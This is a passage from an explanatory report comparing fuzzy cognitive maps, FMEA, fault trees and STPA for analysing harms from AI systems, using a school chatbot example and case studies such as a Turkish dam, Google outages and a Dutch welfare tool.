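Another weakness of linear maps is that values can fall below zero. Suppose that chatbot use reduces visits to the nurse, and visits reduce undetected illness. If zero means the usual number of visits, a value of −0.5 means fewer than usual, and a rise in undetected illness makes sense. But if zero means no visits at all, −0.5 is an impossible value, and the rise in illness calculated from it is meaningless.

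Many analysts avoid this by passing each node's total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps every value between 0 and 1:

x(n+1) = f(Wx(n) + p), where f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(z − h)))

The number λ sets the curve's steepness, and h sets its midpoint. With λ = 1, h = 0 and the same weights and push, the school's map settles at 0.796 for use, 0.623 for reliance, 0.617 for sleep loss, 0.607 for wrong advice and 0.598 for withdrawal. Reliance is now higher than sleep loss, and wrong advice is higher than withdrawal, which reverses the order of both pairs in the linear version.

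The effect of the evening club almost disappears. Removing the arrow from withdrawal to use lowers wrong advice from 0.607 to 0.606, a fall of 0.2 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the linear version. This is because the slope of this curve, which no parent or pupil chose, is never more than a quarter. Each node therefore passes on at most a quarter of any change in its inputs, and little of the change is left after several arrows.

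Knight and colleagues found similar differences in a map with only three nodes. They tried a linear function, a step function that switches each node fully on or off, and two versions of a sigmoid, and got a different ranking of the nodes from each. A steep sigmoid can also have several steady states, in which case the result may depend on starting values that nobody has measured. Even with the steepness λ set to 1, Knight and colleagues could not guarantee a single steady state for every possible map with four or more nodes. According to *Dynamics of Classical Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2024), some maps never settle and may instead cycle or follow unpredictable patterns.

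### The Humber workshop

These differences affected a real project around the Humber estuary in northern England, where companies were planning to replace fossil fuels with plant-based products. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map* (Penn, Knight and colleagues, 2013) describes a one-day workshop where people from industry, local authorities and non-governmental organisations agreed on 16 factors, linked them with arrows and rated each arrow. A second group, which included a few of the same people, later checked the map and proposed two scenarios, one with locally grown raw material and one with imports.

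Energy production from plants ranked first with both a linear and a sigmoid function, but finance ranked 13th with the linear function and third with the sigmoid. Raw material became more available in both futures with the sigmoid, whereas its availability fell or stayed the same with the linear function. The choice of function could therefore have reversed a planner's conclusion.

In 2016, several of the same researchers concluded that the choice of function often affected the output more than changes to the map did (Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues, *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems*). An analyst can therefore change the answer more by picking a different function than participants can by changing which arrows they draw. The 2016 paper lists 13 workshop participants, while the 2013 report lists 11.

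The sigmoid in this project was also unusually flat. Knight and colleagues set λ to 0.05 to guarantee a single steady state. With a curve that flat, every node scores close to 0.5, and its rank depends almost entirely on the signed sum of its incoming weights. An analyst could get much the same ranking by adding up each row of the matrix. The linear ranking also reflects longer chains of causes, which may be one reason the two rankings disagree.

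### Using structure alone

Moschoyiannis and colleagues addressed this by using only the arrows and no longer calculating values. Their software looks for the smallest sets of nodes that someone would have to control directly to steer the whole map. It finds the largest possible set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Any node that none of these arrows points to needs direct control.

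On the school's map, one such set forms a single chain, from withdrawal to use, sleep loss, reliance and wrong advice. No arrow in the chain leads into withdrawal, so in principle someone who could raise and lower pupils' withdrawal at will could steer everything else on the map. A school has much less control than that over friendships, and the method does not explain how to use the control it has.

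The Humber map with imported raw material required control of six nodes, and there were six possible combinations. One of the nodes was international instability, which participants considered impossible to control. Asking different groups what they could influence was more useful, because it showed that local authorities and industry had more options together than either had alone. Industry rated by-products as easy to control, while local authorities rated them as hard. The authorities rated flood risk as medium, but industry rated it as hard.

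Structural analysis avoids inventing a curve, but it ignores the strengths of the arrows, so it cannot compare the evening club with lessons in checking. It also depends heavily on which arrows people remembered to draw, which Moschoyiannis and colleagues list as a limitation. The school is better served by the earlier suggestion of Penn and colleagues, who calculated with both functions and put more trust in results that held under both. On the school's map, lessons in checking reduce wrong advice the most with either function, though this agreement does not show that the arrows are correct.

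### What averaging does to a minority

So far the school has had one agreed set of weights. If people draw their own maps, someone has to combine them. The usual method is to put all the maps on one list of nodes and average the weights, counting a missing arrow as 0. As Dadaşer Çelik and colleagues note, arrows with the same sign reinforce each other and arrows with opposite signs cancel. If a father gives the arrow from use to withdrawal a weight of 0.6 and his daughter gives it −0.6, because she practises difficult conversations with the chatbot, the combined map shows no arrow, just as it would if neither of them had thought of one.

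Averaging can also hide a loop. In a group of 20 pupils, for example, all might give the arrow from use to withdrawal a weight of 0.5, while only two draw an arrow back, with a weight of 0.9, because they have nobody else to talk to at night. The average weight of the arrow back is then 0.09. On the combined map, the loop increases a push of 1 to 1.05, a change small enough to ignore. On the two isolated pupils' maps, it increases the same push to 1.82.

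The average counts the other 18 pupils as denying the effect, though most of them may never have considered it. The school should ask them about the arrow before recording a zero. It should also record how many people drew each arrow and the average among them, and run the calculation separately for groups whose lives may differ.

One measure of disagreement is entropy, which Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2021), in *FCMpy*, include in their software for building these maps:

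R = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i. R is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half say "high" and half say "very high". But R is also 1 if half say that the chatbot greatly increases isolation and half say that it greatly reduces it, because the formula doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. When two of 20 pupils say "very high" and the other 18 say "no effect", R is only 0.47. A team that investigated only arrows with high entropy would therefore discuss a trivial difference in wording before it considered those two pupils' answers.

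Dadaşer Çelik and colleagues compared groups before combining their maps. They collected 44 causal maps of a Turkish lake and its surroundings, 34 from villagers and local decision-makers and ten from government and non-governmental organisations. Agriculture was the most central node for the local people, while for the organisations it was education, meaning education of the local people. An average of all 44 maps would have given the organisations less than a quarter of the weight. If most of the maps had come from the organisations, the local people would have had the smaller share.

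### Maps by people in the path of a dam

Özesmi, in *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Of Local People Impacted By Dam Construction*, used the method with people who would be affected by someone else's decision. A planned dam on the Çoruh River in north-eastern Turkey would flood the town of Yusufeli and some or all of 17 villages, affecting about 16,000 people. The state water authority wanted to know their demands before construction.

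Özesmi visited village heads, the head of a local organisation, and their spouses. He first showed each couple a map about traffic accidents, so they could learn the method without being led towards an answer. He then asked what would increase or decrease people's welfare during resettlement after the dam was built, and how those things affected each other. The 26 participants drew 13 maps, which took 56 minutes each on average. By the last map, each interview was adding about three new items. The combined map had 97 nodes and 360 arrows.

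All 13 maps included schools. Roads, jobs and advance payment for the land each appeared in 12. Apart from welfare, jobs had the highest centrality, at 4.15. Advance payment ranked seventh, at 1.85, yet it raised welfare the most in Özesmi's simulations. A planner who read only the centrality table could have given it low priority.

Özesmi also reports that several policies together raised welfare by more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra benefit may come from the sigmoid function he used rather than from anything the villagers said. The lower part of a sigmoid curve gets steeper as the input rises, so two changes made together can have more effect than they would separately. In a linear map, the separate effects just add up.

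Özesmi's question took the dam for granted, but four of the 13 maps still included "being able to stay where they are now". Its centrality on the combined map was 1.50, far below that of jobs, but the combined map averages over all 13 maps, including the nine that left the item out. Among the couples who mentioned each item, and ignoring arrows that cancelled, the average centrality is about 4.9 for staying and 4.5 for jobs. Staying was therefore at least as central on the maps that included it as jobs were on the maps that included them.

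The study shows that people without technical training can draw detailed maps in about an hour, but the demands of 13 couples, mostly village heads and their spouses, may not have matched those of 16,000 people. Özesmi judged that women's concerns were sufficiently represented, but husbands and wives drew each map together, so nobody can tell where they disagreed.

### Which uses hold up

Comparing remedies is defensible if the team also finds out what would change their ranking. On the school's linear map, lessons in checking halve wrong advice, and the evening club removes the loop's amplification. The lessons do more if the loop's gain is below 0.5, and the club does more if it is above 0.5. The weights of the other arrows don't affect this comparison, so the choice depends on the gain, and the school can look for evidence of how strongly isolation increases use and use increases isolation.

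Finding loops is safer still, because a loop depends only on which arrows exist and their signs, not on the function the analyst chooses. On a map with 360 arrows, people would miss many loops without software, but each loop it finds is still only a hypothesis about the world.

Maps can also expose disagreement about causes, particularly if the team compares them before averaging them. They are less helpful when people agree about causes but disagree about what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Disputes about extinction and jobs came mainly from causal beliefs and forecasts, but values and definitions played a larger part in disputes about human relationships. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the reductions in loneliness cited by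 Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of an AI companion company. He questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the same good as comfort from a human one. The study covered podcast guests, not parents and pupils, but the father and daughter who disagree about her evenings could also agree on every causal link and still disagree about what matters.

The values on the map are not probabilities. The value of 0.58 for wrong advice does not mean a 58 per cent chance of wrong advice, and the value of 1.43 for use cannot be a probability because it is above 1. Sigmoid values are easier to mistake for probabilities because they always lie between 0 and 1. With h = 0, a node that nothing affects has a value of 0.5, which can look like an even chance of harm.

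The map's output is not defensible as a forecast either, although some researchers describe it as one. Hobbs, Ludsin and colleagues (2002), in *Fuzzy cognitive mapping as a tool to define management objectives*, write that a map translates expert knowledge into "predictions" of how management will affect an ecosystem. They recommend it where validated quantitative models are impractical, and in those cases nobody has checked the map's weights against measurements. The steps in the calculation also don't represent a fixed length of time. Pupils may lose sleep within a day and friends over a year, but the calculation updates both at every step. The school therefore cannot use the map to predict how much wrong advice pupils will follow next term.

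## How does hazard analysis find dangers that no single failure explains?

A causal map shows how one harm may lead to another, but not who was supposed to prevent the harm or what they knew at the time. Hazard analysts start with the system's design and work out how it could lead to a loss, meaning an outcome that a stakeholder will not accept. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed this century, covers failures of individual parts, as older methods do, but also unsafe interactions between parts that all work.

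### Scoring failures one at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, goes through a system component by component. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, in a magazine article (AIChE (2025)), traces it to a military procedure of 1949. For each component, analysts list the ways it can fail, with the causes and effects of each. They then rank how severe the worst effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the ranks:

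risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team deals with the highest scores first.

Suppose that the school's vendor, worried about the Friday night example, adds two safeguards. A filter recognises emergencies in what a pupil types and makes the chatbot tell her to call an ambulance. A separate program scans the conversations and phones a duty teacher. Four rows of the FMEA might look like this, with invented ranks:

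| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot refers a cookery question to the nurse | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 |
| Chatbot gives a dangerous dose for a painkiller | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Filter misses an overdose, but the teacher gets a call | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Scanner misses an overdose, but the filter responds | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |

A needless referral scores higher than advice that could kill someone. The ranks only give an order, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2 but not five times as bad, yet multiplying the ranks treats it as five times as bad. If the vendor had numbered its worst category 12 instead of 10, the painkiller advice would have come first, by 96 to 90, even though nobody had changed their judgment of either failure.

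The last two rows each have a severity of only 4 because the analyst assumed that the other safeguard would work. Better numbers would not fix this, because no row covers both safeguards missing the same overdose. As with guide words, there are too many pairs to give each its own row. The nurse's weekend has no row either, because her room is closed as the school planned, which is not a failure.

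Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, extend FMEA beyond components by looking for failure modes in each exchange between a person and an AI system, then tracing their causes and effects. In their invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order for planes, and the air traffic controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the system, or may follow it without understanding it. The analysis still starts from something that goes wrong in one exchange. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether it finds more than ordinary FMEA.

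### When two safeguards fail together

A fault tree can represent both safeguards failing at once. The analyst works back from the unwanted event at the top of the tree to its causes, then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the unwanted event. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015).

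At the school, the top event is that nobody responds to an overdose, and below it an "and" joins the failure of the filter to the failure of the scanner. Suppose each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 times.

But the vendor may have trained both programs on the same examples, so that a new slang word for the tablets gets past both. Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from causes like this, which always defeat both. The other nine tenths are independent. The probability is now

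0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

or about once in 925 times, 11 times as often as before. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared causes.

The school therefore gains more from a mediocre safeguard of a different kind than from another good one of the same kind. A third program with the same blind spot would lower the probability by 7 per cent, from 0.001081 to about 0.001001. A mother who looks in on her daughter only every other night would halve the original probability, if her visits have nothing to do with slang. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to overlook dependencies between events.

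The arithmetic is only as good as the tree, and someone had to think of the overdose, both safeguards and the slang to put them in it. The conditions behind the Friday night example would fit into a tree too, but none of them is a failure, so an analyst listing failures would have little reason to include them.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson's account of accidents centers on cases in which nothing breaks. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) retells one from a talk she gave. During a training exercise, a fighter pilot aimed at another aircraft, selected the tube holding a dummy missile, and fired, but the plane launched a live missile instead. An antenna was blocking the dummy's tube, and the plane's selection system was designed to substitute another missile when the chosen tube was blocked.

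*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose software prevented the thrust reversers, which help to stop the plane, from deploying in the air. The software used the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels to judge whether the plane had landed. In one unusual landing, the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override the software. The plane ran off the runway, crashed and caught fire.

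In Leveson's model, called STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system failed to keep it within safe limits. A controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, list four things a controller needs, which Leveson took from earlier work on cybernetics: a goal, a way to act, a model of what it is controlling, and a way to observe it. The school's chatbot has the goal of getting pupils to help, and it can act by referring them. But in its model the nurse is always there, and the chatbot cannot observe whether she is there or whether the pupil went to her. In the requirements framework, this false model is the false domain assumption.

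Google suffered an outage of this kind in 2021. The company gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, this program received figures that greatly understated one critical service's usage. It calculated a much smaller quota, as its designers intended, then waited several weeks before applying the change so that somebody could step in. But nobody received a warning, and when the smaller quota took effect there was a major outage.

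Someone looking for the broken part would find the faulty figures. Someone using Leveson's model would also look at the weeks of waiting, when the system was already in a hazardous state and anyone who knew could have stopped the change. A hazard often lasts much longer than the accident, which gives people more time to act. At the school, the hazard starts when the nurse goes home on Friday afternoon, hours before any pupil takes a tablet.

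### The four steps of STPA

**Losses and hazards.** STPA turns this model into a procedure. The analyst starts with what stakeholders value and restates each value as a loss. The nurse wants pupils to stay alive, so one loss is the death or injury of a pupil. A pupil wants to confide in something without her parents finding out, so another is the loss of her privacy. Her father wants her to keep her friends, so a third is the loss of her friendships. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to examine AI ethics, also allows losses of fairness or reputation. A loss should not mention its causes, according to Google workshop slides published by the computing association USENIX (2025), so "the nurse is away" does not count as one.

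Next, the analyst writes down the hazards and inverts each into a safety constraint:

| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury of a pupil | Pupils can use the chatbot at times when it cannot put them in touch with anyone able to help | Whenever pupils can use the chatbot, it must be able to put them in touch within ten minutes with someone able to help |
| Loss of a pupil's privacy | Adults can read what a pupil has told the chatbot in confidence | No adult may read a pupil's conversation unless her life is in danger |

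The ten-minute figure does not follow from the hazard, so a doctor would have to supply it. The constraints also conflict, because a program that scans for emergencies and phones a teacher protects pupils' lives but takes away some of their privacy. It is better to find this conflict while drawing up the table, before the vendor builds the scanner.

**The control structure.** The second step is a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. For the school, the main connections are these:

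| Controller | Directs | By means of | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head teacher | Vendor | A contract | A usage report each term |
| Head teacher | Nurse | Hours and budget | The number of visits |
| Vendor | Chatbot | Instructions and updates | Records of conversations |
| Chatbot | Pupil | Advice and referrals | Whatever she types |
| Nurse | Pupil | Care | What the pupil tells her |

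The analysis is useful because it exposes gaps. The nurse and the vendor have no way to share information, so the vendor does not learn her hours and she does not learn how many pupils the chatbot has sent to her. The head teacher sees visits fall and may conclude that pupils are healthier.

**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is an instruction or decision that leads to a hazard. The analyst takes each action in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe in each of four ways. Here the action is telling a pupil where to get help after an overdose:

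| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The chatbot only offers sympathy |
| Given, but wrong | It sends her to a nurse who is away until Monday |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It asks how she feels for 20 minutes before it mentions an ambulance |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It drops the subject when she changes it |

A full entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and a link to the hazard. The context matters because the same referral is sensible in other contexts, such as on a Wednesday morning.

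**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why an unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might have no effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss group the answers into four kinds. The controller may behave wrongly, as when the chatbot's instructions tell it to name the nurse at all hours. It may receive wrong information or none, as when nobody updates its timetable when the nurse is ill. Its action may never arrive, as when the school's network blocks the link to a helpline. Or the thing it controls may not respond as expected, as when the pupil reads the message but does not ring because she is afraid her parents will hear.

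These steps produce all three kinds of statement in the requirements framework. Inverting the hazard gives a requirement on the world. Inverting the unsafe action gives a first draft of the specification, which is that the chatbot must not refer a pupil to the nurse when the nurse is away. The chatbot cannot detect whether the nurse is there, so the specification has to forbid referrals outside the nurse's hours in the school's timetable instead. The loss scenarios supply the domain assumptions, including that somebody keeps the timetable correct.

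### PHASE: adapting STPA to AI

Most guidance on STPA covers systems such as nuclear power plants. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the method to three AI systems and presents PHASE, a guideline based on that work for people with no training in system safety.

The first system, from the Netherlands, uses linear regression to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A clinician makes the final decisions. The second, from Canada, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without human involvement. The third is a class of programs that generate images from text. Some artists use them to plan videos.

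| Case | Sources of information | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | A preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist, and a published paper on the project | Death or injury of a baby; time; the doctor's reputation; patient privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Monthly meetings with two researchers, one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin | Death or injury of the patient; comfort and autonomy; efficiency; money |
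| Image generation | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, drawn from developers and artists | Creativity; diversity; accessibility; efficiency; quality; reputation |

Rismani and colleagues sort the 14 losses into three classes. Two are safety-critical, the traditional kind, such as death. Seven are performance-related, such as lost time, money or reputation. Five are sociotechnical, meaning other harms to people and groups, such as loss of privacy or autonomy. The image generator has no safety-critical losses, so an analyst who counted only death, injury and damage to property or the environment would have found no losses to analyse.

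The list of losses depends on who was consulted. Only the artists in the third case used the system under study, and the listed sources for the two medical cases include no patients or parents. A parent might have named other losses, such as the distress of repeated false alarms and blood tests. The lead author carried out all three analyses, which the co-authors reviewed, and then checked the results with experts and against published research.

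Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, with different boundaries. Those for the sepsis warning cover data collection, model development and hospital use. In the data collection diagram, every controller is a person or a team. In one of the insulin diagrams, the controllers include the learning program and the pump. The sepsis warning's place in the diagram depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the warning, it is information for them, but if they must act on it, the software controls the doctors. The analyst therefore has to determine which controls the other before drawing the arrow between them.

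Learned models are also hard to describe as system components, because developers choose the training data and architecture but do not directly control what the model learns, and sometimes do not understand it.

### From a baby's death to a requirement

The sepsis case shows how one loss leads through the steps:

1. The loss is the death or injury of a premature baby.
2. The hazard is that a clinician misdiagnoses the baby.
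3. In the control structure, the software warns the doctor, who orders a blood test and decides on treatment.
4. The unsafe control action is that the doctor orders the wrong test, or orders it at the wrong time.
5. In the loss scenario, the doctor does not understand why the alarm went off.

The chain in *From Silos to Systems* ends there. A hospital could extend it with a requirement like this invented example: "Each alarm must show the three measurements that raised the estimated risk most, and in a trial with recorded cases, doctors who see the alarm must order the appropriate test within 30 minutes in at least 95% of cases." A programmer can implement the first half. The second half tests whether the explanation helps doctors, which inspecting the software would not reveal. Doctors would have to choose the figures.

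Another chain of events starts during data preparation. Rismani and colleagues point out that the team could include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them could score well in tests because it had learned to detect that suspicion. It would then alert doctors to cases they already suspected and give no warning for babies nobody was worried about. A suitable requirement would be that every measurement the model uses must date from before the first recorded suspicion, which an auditor can check against the timestamps.

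There are three types of unsafe control action in the study. These examples belong to the first, poor design decisions and misuse. The second is malfunction, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. The third is poor communication, as when the developers of an image generator receive the wrong safety requirements, or receive them too close to launch to act on them. A test of the finished model could reveal that a filter was weak, but not that the analyst responsible had no time to review the data.

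Four graduate students took part in the guideline's pilot, and their comments led to clearer wording. There seems to be no published account of a company or another research team applying it since. Researchers have applied STPA without PHASE to other AI systems, including an agent that manages a calendar.

### Does STPA find more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. For each task, the group had two hours of training and then two hours to list software safety requirements.

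| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements reported | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA came first on both measures of output, and the study reports significant differences in effectiveness and in time. STPA produced 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA but took 23 per cent longer, so it produced only about 10 per cent more per minute. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so some may have run out of time.

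The first row adds up to 1, so each figure is a method's share of all the requirements the groups wrote down. It does not measure how many requirements all three methods missed, or how important the recorded ones were. The types in the second row came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may favour her method. Each average is also based on only three group reports.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion but are less independent. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite Leveson and colleagues' case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that a standard aerospace process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension it proposes that also models the development process and the inner functions of a machine-learning system. It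 reports that STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but that DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. An analyst who draws more control actions will list more ways for them to be unsafe. None of these comparisons followed a system into use to see which hazards were real.

### What happened at Google

Google has used STPA on working software for several years, so its experience shows more about how much work the method takes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took "engineer-weeks" and that the analyses found hundreds of scenarios that engineers could address before an outage occurred. The company does not say how many of these scenarios would have caused an outage, or how many its usual reviews would have found anyway.

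The problems were in the information that programs send back after receiving instructions. Engineers had designed the instructions carefully but had paid much less attention to this feedback. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a diagram with only four boxes in which the team immediately noticed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. A typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, which is small enough for a school to attempt.

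Teaching people to draw such a diagram was difficult. Google began its training in 2021 with a class of 40. In a later two-day course on control structures, seven participants modelled seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. They also found it hard to teach participants to choose the right level of detail in the time. A three-day workshop on the whole method filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. According to Holthaus, most of those who came enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. Google then split the course into short videos with homework, so that people would start analysing their own systems as they learned.

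Google was still teaching STPA in March 2026, when Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026) ran an afternoon conference session, *STPA for Software Workshop*. They write that most of the outages nobody is looking for come from complex interactions, even when every part works to its specification. This is the best reason to use STPA, but the claim comes from people who promote the method.

### What counts against STPA

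STPA takes a lot of work, though the amount varies with the system. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes a small analysis of a Google programme that selected training materials about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 hours in total. The school could manage an analysis of that size if it covered only emergencies at night, but it could not analyse every conversation a general-purpose chatbot might have. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* "recommends" causal mapping and bow ties but only "encourages" STPA, which is its weakest grade of endorsement.

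Companies may not make time for STPA. Rismani and colleagues cite studies of responsible AI practitioners, who were frustrated that they had no systematic way to connect particular harms with the means of preventing them. STPA offers one, but the same research found that ethics frameworks often fail for lack of incentives, money and staff, and Rismani and colleagues expect this to hinder STPA too. Language models can save time by drafting some of the tables, if somebody competent checks them.

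The results also depend on the analyst, who chooses the boundary, the boxes and the losses. If the vendor draws the school's diagram, it may leave out the nurse, and no later step would add her. FMEA and fault trees depend on their analysts too, but a complete set of STPA tables can look more objective than it is. Rismani and colleagues warn that a poor analysis could be used to justify an unsafe design. Having two teams draw the diagram separately would expose some of the differences in their choices, particularly if one team is made up of outsiders, as in the study of Dutch welfare.

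STPA produces no probabilities. A school with 40 loss scenarios and money to address five of them needs to know which are likely, and Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. They add that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk. For a new chatbot, most of the numbers would be guesses, and a false figure of one in 10,000 could do more harm than having none. STPA and fault tree analysis can work together. An STPA scenario in which new slang defeats both the filter and the scanner identifies the shared cause missing from the fault tree. The vendor can then measure how often this happens by testing both programs on the same messages.

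Some losses may justify action without an estimate of their probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates for the remaining risks. The school could treat the lack of any help at night as unacceptable and spend its limited budget on the other risks according to their likelihood.

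Diffuse social harm is harder to fit into STPA, which describes every relationship as control and feedback. Rismani and colleagues admit that this leaves out much of how people influence one another and make decisions together. Pupils who see their friends confide in the chatbot begin to do the same, but no pupil controls the others. No single wrong instruction explains the widening gap between pupils who learn with the chatbot and those who let it do their work. Adding "society" to the diagram as a controller of every pupil would not help anyone prevent the harm.

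A causal map suits such harms better because it can show causes and effects that nobody controls. STPA becomes useful again once somebody can act on part of the problem. The head teacher can decide which homework pupils may do with the chatbot, and to decide this she needs to know how the weaker pupils are getting on without it. If she receives only the vendor's usage report, the control structure will show that she has no way to find this out.

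## What do outside stakeholders add when they draw the system themselves?

Whoever draws a control structure can leave out people who matter, such as the school nurse. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues tried to address this for a Dutch city's welfare tool by drafting a diagram and asking people inside and outside the city administration to correct it.

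### The tool and its public record

Caseworkers in the unnamed city use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. A contractor called Bizzomate turned the written law into rules, and legal experts checked them. Avola applies these rules to an applicant's records and makes a recommendation, but the caseworker decides. Because Avola does not learn from data, the study provides evidence about the organisation around an automated system, but little about the opacity of learned models.

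The city publishes a register of its algorithms, with 18 in use, and labels Avola high risk. Avola's entry lists the data sets it uses and the laws it implements, states that caseworkers make the final decision, and explains how to complain and request documents. The entry gives only a "Yes" on whether the city has assessed the risks to data protection and fundamental rights.

### Five stages, eight people

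The researchers first interviewed four municipal employees. Three worked on algorithm governance, which includes keeping the register, and the fourth was the product owner, who commissions and manages Avola's development. In the second stage the researchers drafted a map of Avola and the bodies around it. By then they had seen internal documents as well as the register, but the map mostly showed what the register disclosed.

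Four outsiders joined for the third stage, a workshop on what they expected from the register. Two were researchers for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city and can investigate the city. The others were a legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and a policy adviser at the Open State Foundation, both civil society organisations.

The mapping came fourth, in two three-hour workshops, one for municipal staff and one for the outsiders. The product owner and one of the governance staff did not take part, so two insiders and four outsiders drew maps. After a 20-minute example of STPA on a different welfare system, they received the draft on a large sheet of paper and a worksheet with 11 questions, including where they would place themselves on the map, what was missing, and what assumptions they had to make. They worked alone for 40 minutes, then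 compared notes.

Finally, the researchers merged the six annotated maps into one and coloured each addition by group. A box that only one person drew therefore stays visible, whereas averaging the maps might have removed it. The researchers carried out the STPA themselves because they considered the whole procedure too complex for the participants.

### What each group added

Municipal staff filled in the top of the map. They explained that the city's aldermen commission both Avola and the register, and rely on the risk assessments when they approve or reject a system. They also added the city council, the interior ministry and both houses of parliament above the aldermen.

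The civil society staff added places to complain: the Dutch data protection authority, the civil courts, the ombudsman and the routes the AI Act offers. They thought few citizens would manage to make a formal request for documents. They also asked who had taken part in the risk assessments, whether the assessments still applied to the current version of Avola, what the incident reports contained, and who Bizzomate answered to.

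The ombudsman's researchers added the least to the drawing of the system. Their additions were mainly counsellors and organisations that support young people. They asked whether applicants know which data the city uses about them, and which department handles requests for documents.

The insiders knew who has authority over the tool, while the outsiders knew where people turn when a decision goes wrong. Both groups started from the same draft, which makes this a rare direct comparison of what insiders and outsiders see in one system. But there were twice as many outsiders, and they had already spent a workshop discussing the register, so comparing how much each group contributed would be unfair.

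### From an old record to a refused benefit

One of the ombudsman's researchers noted on the map that checking an applicant's details against national databases could fail because the data were out of date. De Troya and colleagues built a loss scenario on this note. The population register might, for example, still list a woman's partner at her address after he has moved out.

Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong household and recommends a refusal. The caseworker may trust the recommendation because the program "implements the law" and so seems immune to the biases of systems that learn from data. Agreeing may also be easier if the caseworker is short of time and has to justify any deviation to quality assurance staff. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, and the woman loses a benefit she is entitled to.

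When she complains, the city passes the complaint to her caseworker, who may be the person who missed the error. Even if the caseworker corrects it, the city may learn nothing about other applicants. The city's fundamental rights assessment describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a count, nobody notices a pattern or asks Bizzomate for a change, so the next applicant in the same position gets the same recommendation. If the woman goes to the ombudsman, the assessment is of little help because it mentions "legal tests" before launch without describing them.

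De Troya and colleagues name three hazards that the register alone did not reveal: wrongful denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and citizens' inability to contest a wrong decision. The register presents the caseworker and the complaints procedure as safeguards, and the scenario explains how both could fail. It is less clear how much of this came from the drawing. The parts of the scenario have different sources:

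| Part of the scenario | Source |
|---|---|
| The caseworker has the final say | The public register |
| An applicant's data may be out of date | An ombudsman researcher, on the map |
| The register does not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide | The civil society legal adviser |
| People over-rely on automated advice | Earlier research |
| Complaints go to the responsible caseworker | An interview with municipal staff |
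| The city does not track errors | The internal assessment |

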